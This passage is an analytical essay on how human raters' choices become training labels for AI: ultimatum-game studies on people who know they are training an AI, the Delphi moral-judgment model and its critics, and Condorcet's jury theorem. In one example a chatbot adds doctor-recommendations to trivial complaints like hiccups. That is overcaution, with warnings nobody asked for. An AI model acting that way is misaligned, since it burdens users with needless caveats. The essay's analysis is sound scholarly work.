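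Some versions of the experiment tested other explanations. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes one in which nobody in the study would meet the AI afterwards. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that people were hoping for a favor in return. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* describes another version, in which the researchers removed the webcam picture in case it made people feel watched. The trainers still gave up money, but they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and removing the picture wouldn't prevent that.

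Participants came back two or three days later to play again, and the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time kept rejecting unfair offers more often than those who had not, even though the first session had lasted only about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become a habit.

A participant might also have thought about what an AI should offer, decided that $2 was unacceptable, and kept to that opinion. Another might have wanted to be consistent. In any of these cases, a developer who wanted to know how people choose when they aren't teaching would need to ask people who had never trained the system, rather than asking former trainers again.

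### Intuition or deliberation

In the earlier studies, the AI was learning to make offers. In three later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to offers, which they or other participants would make in a later session. Trainers who would make those offers themselves therefore had more financial reason not to teach the AI to reject unfair ones.

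Participants who would later make offers to the AI could profit twice by accepting a bad split. Suppose a participant accepts $2 of $10 in the first session and the AI learns to do the same. In the second session, she can offer the AI $2 and keep $8. If she had rejected the $2, she would have earned nothing in the first session and might have had to offer the AI $5 in the second, keeping $5 instead of $8.

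Treiman and colleagues measured whether people accepted or rejected the offers. They reasoned that participants who deliberated would accept unfair offers to maximize their earnings, while those who followed their intuition would reject them. People training the AI rejected unfair offers, so the researchers infer that these participants were relying more on intuition.

The rejections are good evidence against self-interest but weaker evidence of intuition, because people can deliberate about things other than money. A participant might decide after careful thought that an AI shouldn't reward people for making insulting offers, even if she will be one of the people making them, and her choice would look the same as one made out of momentary annoyance.

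Kool had already suggested in the WashU release that participants might not be thinking about future consequences. The researchers hadn't asked about their motives, and the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, the message about training made participants think about fairness more than about teaching the AI. Such a quick reaction can still be a moral judgment, at least by Haidt's definition, and it would be a reaction to the offer itself. Someone who rejects an offer in order to change the AI's behavior may be thinking mainly about its next offers.

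### Teaching the model instead of judging the response

People teach systems for many reasons. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, in the article GovTech republished, that she swipes quickly past some videos so that an algorithm will show her fewer like them. Such choices usually reflect taste. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and sexist messages.

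Treiman and colleagues regard the change in people's behavior as a problem for algorithms meant to learn unbiased representations of human preferences, and for some purposes it clearly is. Treiman gives the example of people who drive especially carefully because a self-driving car is learning from them. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that had learned only from their most careful driving might be more dangerous.

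The control group's choices aren't obviously a better guide to how an AI ought to behave than the choices of people who know they are training one. A person who accepts $2 because she would rather have it than nothing hasn't judged the offer to be fair. She can take the money and still think that an AI shouldn't make such offers. Telling her that an AI will learn from her choice may bring it closer to her moral opinion.

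When raters compare texts, trying to teach the model can have the opposite effect. Suppose a user asks for stretches for a back that is sore from gardening. Response A describes three stretches and adds that he should see a doctor if the pain lasts for weeks. Response B describes only the stretches. The rater thinks A is slightly better, because the advice is sound and takes up only one line. But she has spent the week reading responses that recommend a doctor for hiccups and paper cuts, and she wants the model to stop, so she marks B as much better to make sure it does.

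Her choice does depend on a judgment that the model recommends doctors too often. She can give reasons for it, and she may be wrong if that week's responses were unusual. But her judgment is about the model's habits, and the developer will record it as a judgment that B is better than A.

The effect on the scores could be large. Suppose 60 of 100 raters think A is better and 40 think B is better. If 20 of the 60 choose B to teach the model a lesson, B wins 60 to 40, and the fitted gap r(A) − r(B) falls from ln(60/40), or about 0.41, to about −0.41. Each of the 20 may have wanted only a small correction, but none can see what the others choose. The trained model might then leave out the advice when a user's legs have gone numb.

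The motive could also be moral. A rater who worries that chatbots keep lonely people talking might reject a warm reply she considers harmless, because she wants the model to be less charming in general. She would be acting on a moral judgment, but it would be a mistake to conclude from her label that she thought this reply was worse.

A developer could measure this effect by giving two groups of raters the same pairs and the same question. He would tell one group that their choices will train the model, and the other that he will use theirs only to evaluate it. Both statements would have to be true. If the first group chose B much more often, some of its members were probably choosing the response they wanted the model to learn from, even when they thought the other was better. To identify them, he could ask each rater which response is better and, as a separate question, which one the model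 should learn from.

### From money offers to chatbot responses

Participants pressed a key to accept or reject each offer and did not have to say whether it was fair. Raters, by contrast, usually answer a question that contains an evaluative word, and the wording can affect what they choose. Asking which response is better may keep some raters focused on the responses rather than on what they would like to teach the AI.

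Rejecting an offer also cost the participants money. A rater normally loses nothing by choosing B, unless her employer pays her to match a checker. She can therefore push the model in some direction more easily, but her choice is weaker evidence of how much she cares.

In the game, anyone can see that $5 out of $10 is an equal split. Treiman and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that fairness is often harder to define. People disagree, for example, about whether a fair system for allocating kidneys should give priority to the patients who have waited longest, the younger ones or the most urgent cases. Raters who all wanted to teach a chatbot to be fair might therefore teach it different ideas of fairness.

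Many raters may not think about training. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether an AI could learn from their decisions in the game, and gave some the option of reading how the AI would use those decisions. Most agreed to the training, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who didn't know about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants spent about as long reading long explanations as short ones, and made similar choices.

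Reading the notice about data was voluntary, so the people who read it may have differed from the rest to begin with. They might have been more conscientious, for example, and cared more about fairness. Still, the finding suggests that knowing about the training isn't always enough to change people's choices. In the 2023 experiments, the trainers saw a reminder in every round. A contractor with three minutes for each task may know that her choices will help train a chatbot and still think only about the two responses or the time limit.

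## Delphi: what follows when the labels are openly moral

The first difficulty with chatbot ratings is telling whether raters are making moral judgments at all. Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, largely avoids this difficulty because people had explicitly judged the actions in its training data to be wrong, acceptable or expected. Users typed a short description of an action, and Delphi returned a judgment such as "it's rude".

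### Training on 1.7 million judgments

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on 1.7 million examples from existing datasets. Most came from a collection in which crowdworkers read about everyday situations and wrote rules of thumb, such as that it's rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Some of these situations came from an advice column and others from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For another of the datasets, the creators chose uncontroversial scenarios and left out dilemmas such as mercy killing.

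Delphi's output could change sensibly with small changes in the description. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On examples that weren't in its training data, Delphi matched the crowd's label 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3. But it made some mistakes that hardly any person would make. It labelled genocide okay "if it creates jobs", and practising the drums okay at 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30.

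The verdict reading holds for these labels largely by design. A crowdworker who calls it rude to mow the lawn late at night is applying a standard rather than reporting a personal dislike. The strong form holds for many of the labels but not all. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out that the data mix moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is health advice, and its output for a Mormon drinking coffee was "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a religious rule.

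Some labels may not even express the crowdworker's own opinion. For one dataset, which supplied 144,000 examples, each crowdworker received a norm and wrote one action that followed it and one that broke it. The second action counted as bad whether or not the crowdworker accepted the norm, much as Raz's Catholic can advise his friend on Jewish law without accepting it himself.

### "People think it's bad" and "it's bad"

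Jiang and colleagues say that they only want to describe moral opinion. They distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad", a fact about what people believe, from "abandoning babies is bad", a claim about how to behave. On their account, the training examples are facts about what people believe, and Delphi predicts what people would say about a new case. They don't endorse any particular judgment in the data.

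Talat and colleagues, writing about the first version of the paper, reject this account. A researcher who surveys moral opinions is describing them, but a system that outputs "it's wrong" for a new situation is, whatever its makers intended, making a moral judgment, which is a claim about how things ought to be. A description of moral opinion can include conflicting views, but a system that gives a single answer can't, and Delphi's answer tends to reflect the most common view. Talat and colleagues observe that most people in some parts of Europe hold discriminatory views about Roma, and that a model trained on crowd judgments could inherit such views.

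In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981 without endorsing the answers. They agree that showing that everyone should follow the most common opinion would take a further argument, which they say they don't offer. They also defend the use of conflicting judgments, arguing that scientists start from conflicting measurements and moral philosophers from conflicting intuitions, so only the final principles have to be consistent.

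The comparison with a survey is statistically fair, but a survey report identifies the group it polled and Delphi's output doesn't. "Most American crowdworkers would probably call this wrong" would convey the same prediction without making a moral judgment. Talat and colleagues themselves accept that a good model of this kind should give roughly the same answers as a poll of the same population. Much of the dispute is therefore about how Delphi's output is worded and how people use it. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the website added a disclaimer within days of its launch, and soon afterwards added terms that users had to accept. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the work, notes that millions of people already rely on systems such as chatbots as decision aids. People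 who use a system this way are unlikely to treat its answers as poll results.

The researchers' treatment of prejudice also went beyond description. They paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 social groups, and counted it as bias whenever Delphi's output denied that a group had a right. They then collected more labels, many of them on questions about identity, and trained a version that denied rights 0.68 percent of the time instead of 1.30 percent. A prejudiced output might accurately predict what prejudiced people would say, and is an error only by the standard of the Declaration. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and call their aims primarily descriptive, with some allowance for counteracting bias.

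### From "judged wrong" to "wrong"

Suppose 80 of 100 careful, sincere raters say it is wrong to read a partner's private messages. Each rater has made a moral claim, but the count only describes the raters' judgments, so it doesn't follow that reading the messages is wrong. Similarly, it could be true that 80 people said the earth was flat, even though the earth is not flat.

Inferring that an action is wrong only from raters' judgments would be the naturalistic fallacy that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker warn about. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they say the extra premise that machines ought to have our values is self-defeating, because people don't even want the values they observe in other people.

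That objection works better against values inferred from behavior than against Delphi's labels. A man who pads his expenses may still say that doing so is wrong, and other people may be willing to share his judgment without wanting to copy his conduct. But people also reject many of one another's moral judgments, so the claim that "machines ought to share our moral judgments" still needs a defense.

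In their later paper, Kim and colleagues instead start from three ethical principles (generalization, utility maximization and respect for autonomy), which they derive from the logical structure of action. They use observation to find out how the principles apply. Raters could then supply relevant facts, such as how betrayed people feel when a partner reads their messages, and the principles would determine whether reading them was wrong. But a developer would have to defend the principles. Jiang and colleagues chose not to build Delphi this way because people don't agree on general moral principles and the team didn't think scientists should impose their own.

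Jiang and colleagues drew on a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. A theorist collects many people's moral judgments and looks for principles that capture the common pattern. This can remove individual quirks, but not a prejudice that most people in the group share. Rawls later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", so that principles can correct judgments as well as the other way round. He and some other philosophers have claimed that a method of this kind can show what is right, but Jiang and colleagues do not argue for that claim themselves.

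### What a rater's answer is for

A developer who wants to infer from raters' answers what the system ought to do needs a premise that connects the two. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and each suggests a different premise. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. In the second, raters provide evidence about some fact or about what a community believes. In the third, raters have authority, and the developer should act on their decision because of who they are.

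For example, a user might ask a chatbot to write a driver a job reference that leaves out his drinking problem. The table shows how a developer could follow Coyne's recommendations to set up the rating work for each role.

| Role | Who should rate | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | As error, which the designers can overrule |
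| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, could this reference put anyone in danger? | As a sign that somebody is mistaken; a majority may be enough to settle it |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Would most people here think this reference was wrong? | As part of the result, so the developer should keep the percentages |
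| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be allowed to write this? | By a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Through extension, the developer learns only what the designers would say. Coyne thinks it suits matters such as tone, where a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds, and it has the advantage of keeping the company responsible for the result. But unless the designers are good judges of right and wrong, extension doesn't support the conclusion that the reference is wrong.

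Authority gives the developer a reason to comply with the group's decision even if he thinks the group made a mistake, so it doesn't show that the reference is wrong either. OpenAI's survey of the public would have had this authority only if the participants had been representative and OpenAI had agreed to be bound by their choices. Coyne also argues that a developer can't combine authority with extension, because choosing raters who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. A company that chose raters this way and then presented the results as the public's decision would appear to have handed over responsibility that it had kept. Talat and colleagues have a related worry about Delphi. Its answer to a new question depends on the judgments of crowdworkers who never saw the question, so it is unclear who should be held responsible for that answer.

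Delphi provides evidence about opinion, according to its makers. Coyne advises keeping the percentages for that role, but a user who reads "it's wrong" can't tell whether 55 or 95 percent of people would agree.

To conclude that something really is wrong, a developer would have to treat raters' answers as evidence about a fact. Coyne considers this appropriate when a standard holds whatever anyone believes, as with the correct dose of a drug, but not when reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the question. Philosophers have long disputed which of these describes moral questions. Jiang and colleagues say that their method is useful whichever side is right. This is true if the aim is to describe opinion, but a developer who treats raters' answers as evidence of what is right and wrong is assuming that moral standards hold whatever anyone believes.

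### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a result that explains how a majority can be more reliable than its members. He assumed that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each person finds the correct one with the same probability p, independently of the others. If an odd number n of people vote, the probability that the majority is right is

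P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For five raters who are each right 60 percent of the time, this comes to

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right. With 101 such raters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if p is below one half, adding raters makes the majority less reliable.

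| How often each rater is right | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, independently | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 45%, independently | 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 60% on average, with a shared prejudice | 60% | 68% | 80% |

The theorem also gives developers a reason to record the size of the majority, not just the winning answer. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p))ᵐ, where m is the number of votes by which it won. With p at 0.6, a three-to-two majority has odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60 percent chance of being right, the same as asking one rater. A five-to-none majority has about an 88 percent chance.

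The last row of the table shows what can happen when raters' mistakes aren't independent. Raters are right 70 percent of the time on four fifths of the questions. On the other fifth they share a prejudice and are right only 20 percent of the time. Their average accuracy is still 60 percent, and a panel of five does about as well as before. But a panel of 101 is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 80 percent of the time. Adding more raters from the same population can't raise this figure.

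Delphi's crowdworkers may have been in a similar position. Talat and colleagues report that annotators were overwhelmingly white and in the United States in the original datasets that give demographic information, and that several of the datasets drew on the same Reddit forum. A developer with this problem needs raters with different backgrounds more than additional raters. Coyne recommends gathering evidence about harm from a wide range of people, since some harms are easier to anticipate for those who would suffer them.

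Checking whether raters are right more than half the time is harder, because it requires a list of correct answers. A pharmacist can supply one for drug doses, but a developer who writes his own list for moral questions is measuring how well raters extend his own judgments. He could use only questions on which nearly everyone is confident, as one of Delphi's source datasets did, but raters who can tell that torturing a cat is wrong may still do worse than chance on a question where prejudice is common. Talat and colleagues cite past justifications of slavery in the United States and quote John Stuart Mill's remark that what one age universally believes can seem absurd to a later one. If only 45 percent of people had been right about such a question, asking more of them would have made the majority less likely to be right.

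Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is that moral questions have no single answer that can be checked. They discuss a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. An ox has one weight, which anyone with a scale can check. They argue that treating morality the same way is a category error. Jiang and colleagues answer with a similar example, in which the average of many guesses comes close to the number of marbles in a jar. They suggest that if there are objective moral truths, many people's judgments may converge on them in a similar way. They also suggest that if there aren't, the judgments are still a first approximation of the material from which people construct morality.

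A question can have an answer even if nobody can verify it. A crowd that gathered in a medieval square had a definite size even if nobody counted it. But the objection still makes the theorem hard to use. We know Galton's crowd was good at guessing weights because a scale confirmed it, and nothing comparable could show that a crowd is good at judging right and wrong.

If there is no correct answer, the majority view of a large panel is good evidence only of what most people think. The same would be true if Anthropic's raters were just reporting preferences.

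### Votes as judgments

Political philosophers disagree about votes in much the same way. Some think a vote expresses a preference, and that an election should satisfy as many preferences as it can. Others think a vote states an opinion about what would be best for everyone. Suppose 60 people vote for a new road and 41 vote against it. If each voted on whether they would use the road, all 101 may be right about their own interests. If they voted on whether it would serve the common good, one side is mistaken. Ballots, like raters' clicks, don't record which question people were answering.

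David Estlund defends the second view in *Democracy without preference* (1990). His earlier *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* rejects six ways of understanding votes as preferences and argues that votes are better understood as statements about the common interest.

Joshua Cohen's *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986) sets out a similar position in three parts: some decisions are correct by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote, voters express beliefs about which ones are correct, and they adjust those beliefs partly in response to what others think. A developer who treats raters as evidence about a moral fact needs the first part, and the verdict reading is a version of the second. The third is usually missing from rating work, because most raters choose alone and never learn what the others chose. Discussion might make raters more accurate, but it could also spread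 one rater's mistake to the rest, which would weaken the case for relying on a majority.

Kendall and Matsusaka (2025) try to separate voters' common-good considerations from private ones by studying how people's votes move together across issues. In their model, all voters would agree on which policy best served the common good if they were fully informed. Everyone wants protection from crime, for example, but people have different information about what would provide it. An abstract of an earlier draft, posted on Election Law Blog, reports that between 46 and 87 percent of voters on California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020 gave significant weight to the common good. The range is wide, and the result depends on the model because the study infers motives from patterns of votes. But it suggests that people can consider both the common good and their private interests when they vote,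 and raters may do the same when a question doesn't tell them which to use.

The two views also differ over how someone should respond to losing a vote. Rousseau wrote that when the opinion contrary to his own prevails, "this proves merely that I was in error". The political scientists Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld suggested in 1988 that Condorcet's theorem could help explain Rousseau's theory, and Estlund, Waldron and colleagues then debated the comparison. Under the theorem, a voter who loses can have strong reason to defer. If 101 raters are each right 60 percent of the time, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a rater who loses by 60 votes to 41 faces odds of about 2,200 to 1 that she is wrong. If she was only reporting what she liked, the vote gives her no reason to change her mind.

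Estlund argues in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that a democracy shouldn't demand so much deference. He thinks a law can have authority because the procedure behind it tends to produce good decisions, even when a particular decision is bad. Citizens who lose a vote can therefore accept the law without concluding that they were wrong. Coyne mentions Estlund's comparison with juries as a way to combine evidence with authority. In that comparison, verdicts bind us both because jurors are chosen at random and because they tend to find the truth. A rater who loses a vote could similarly agree that the developer should train the model on the majority's answer, while still thinking it is wrong.
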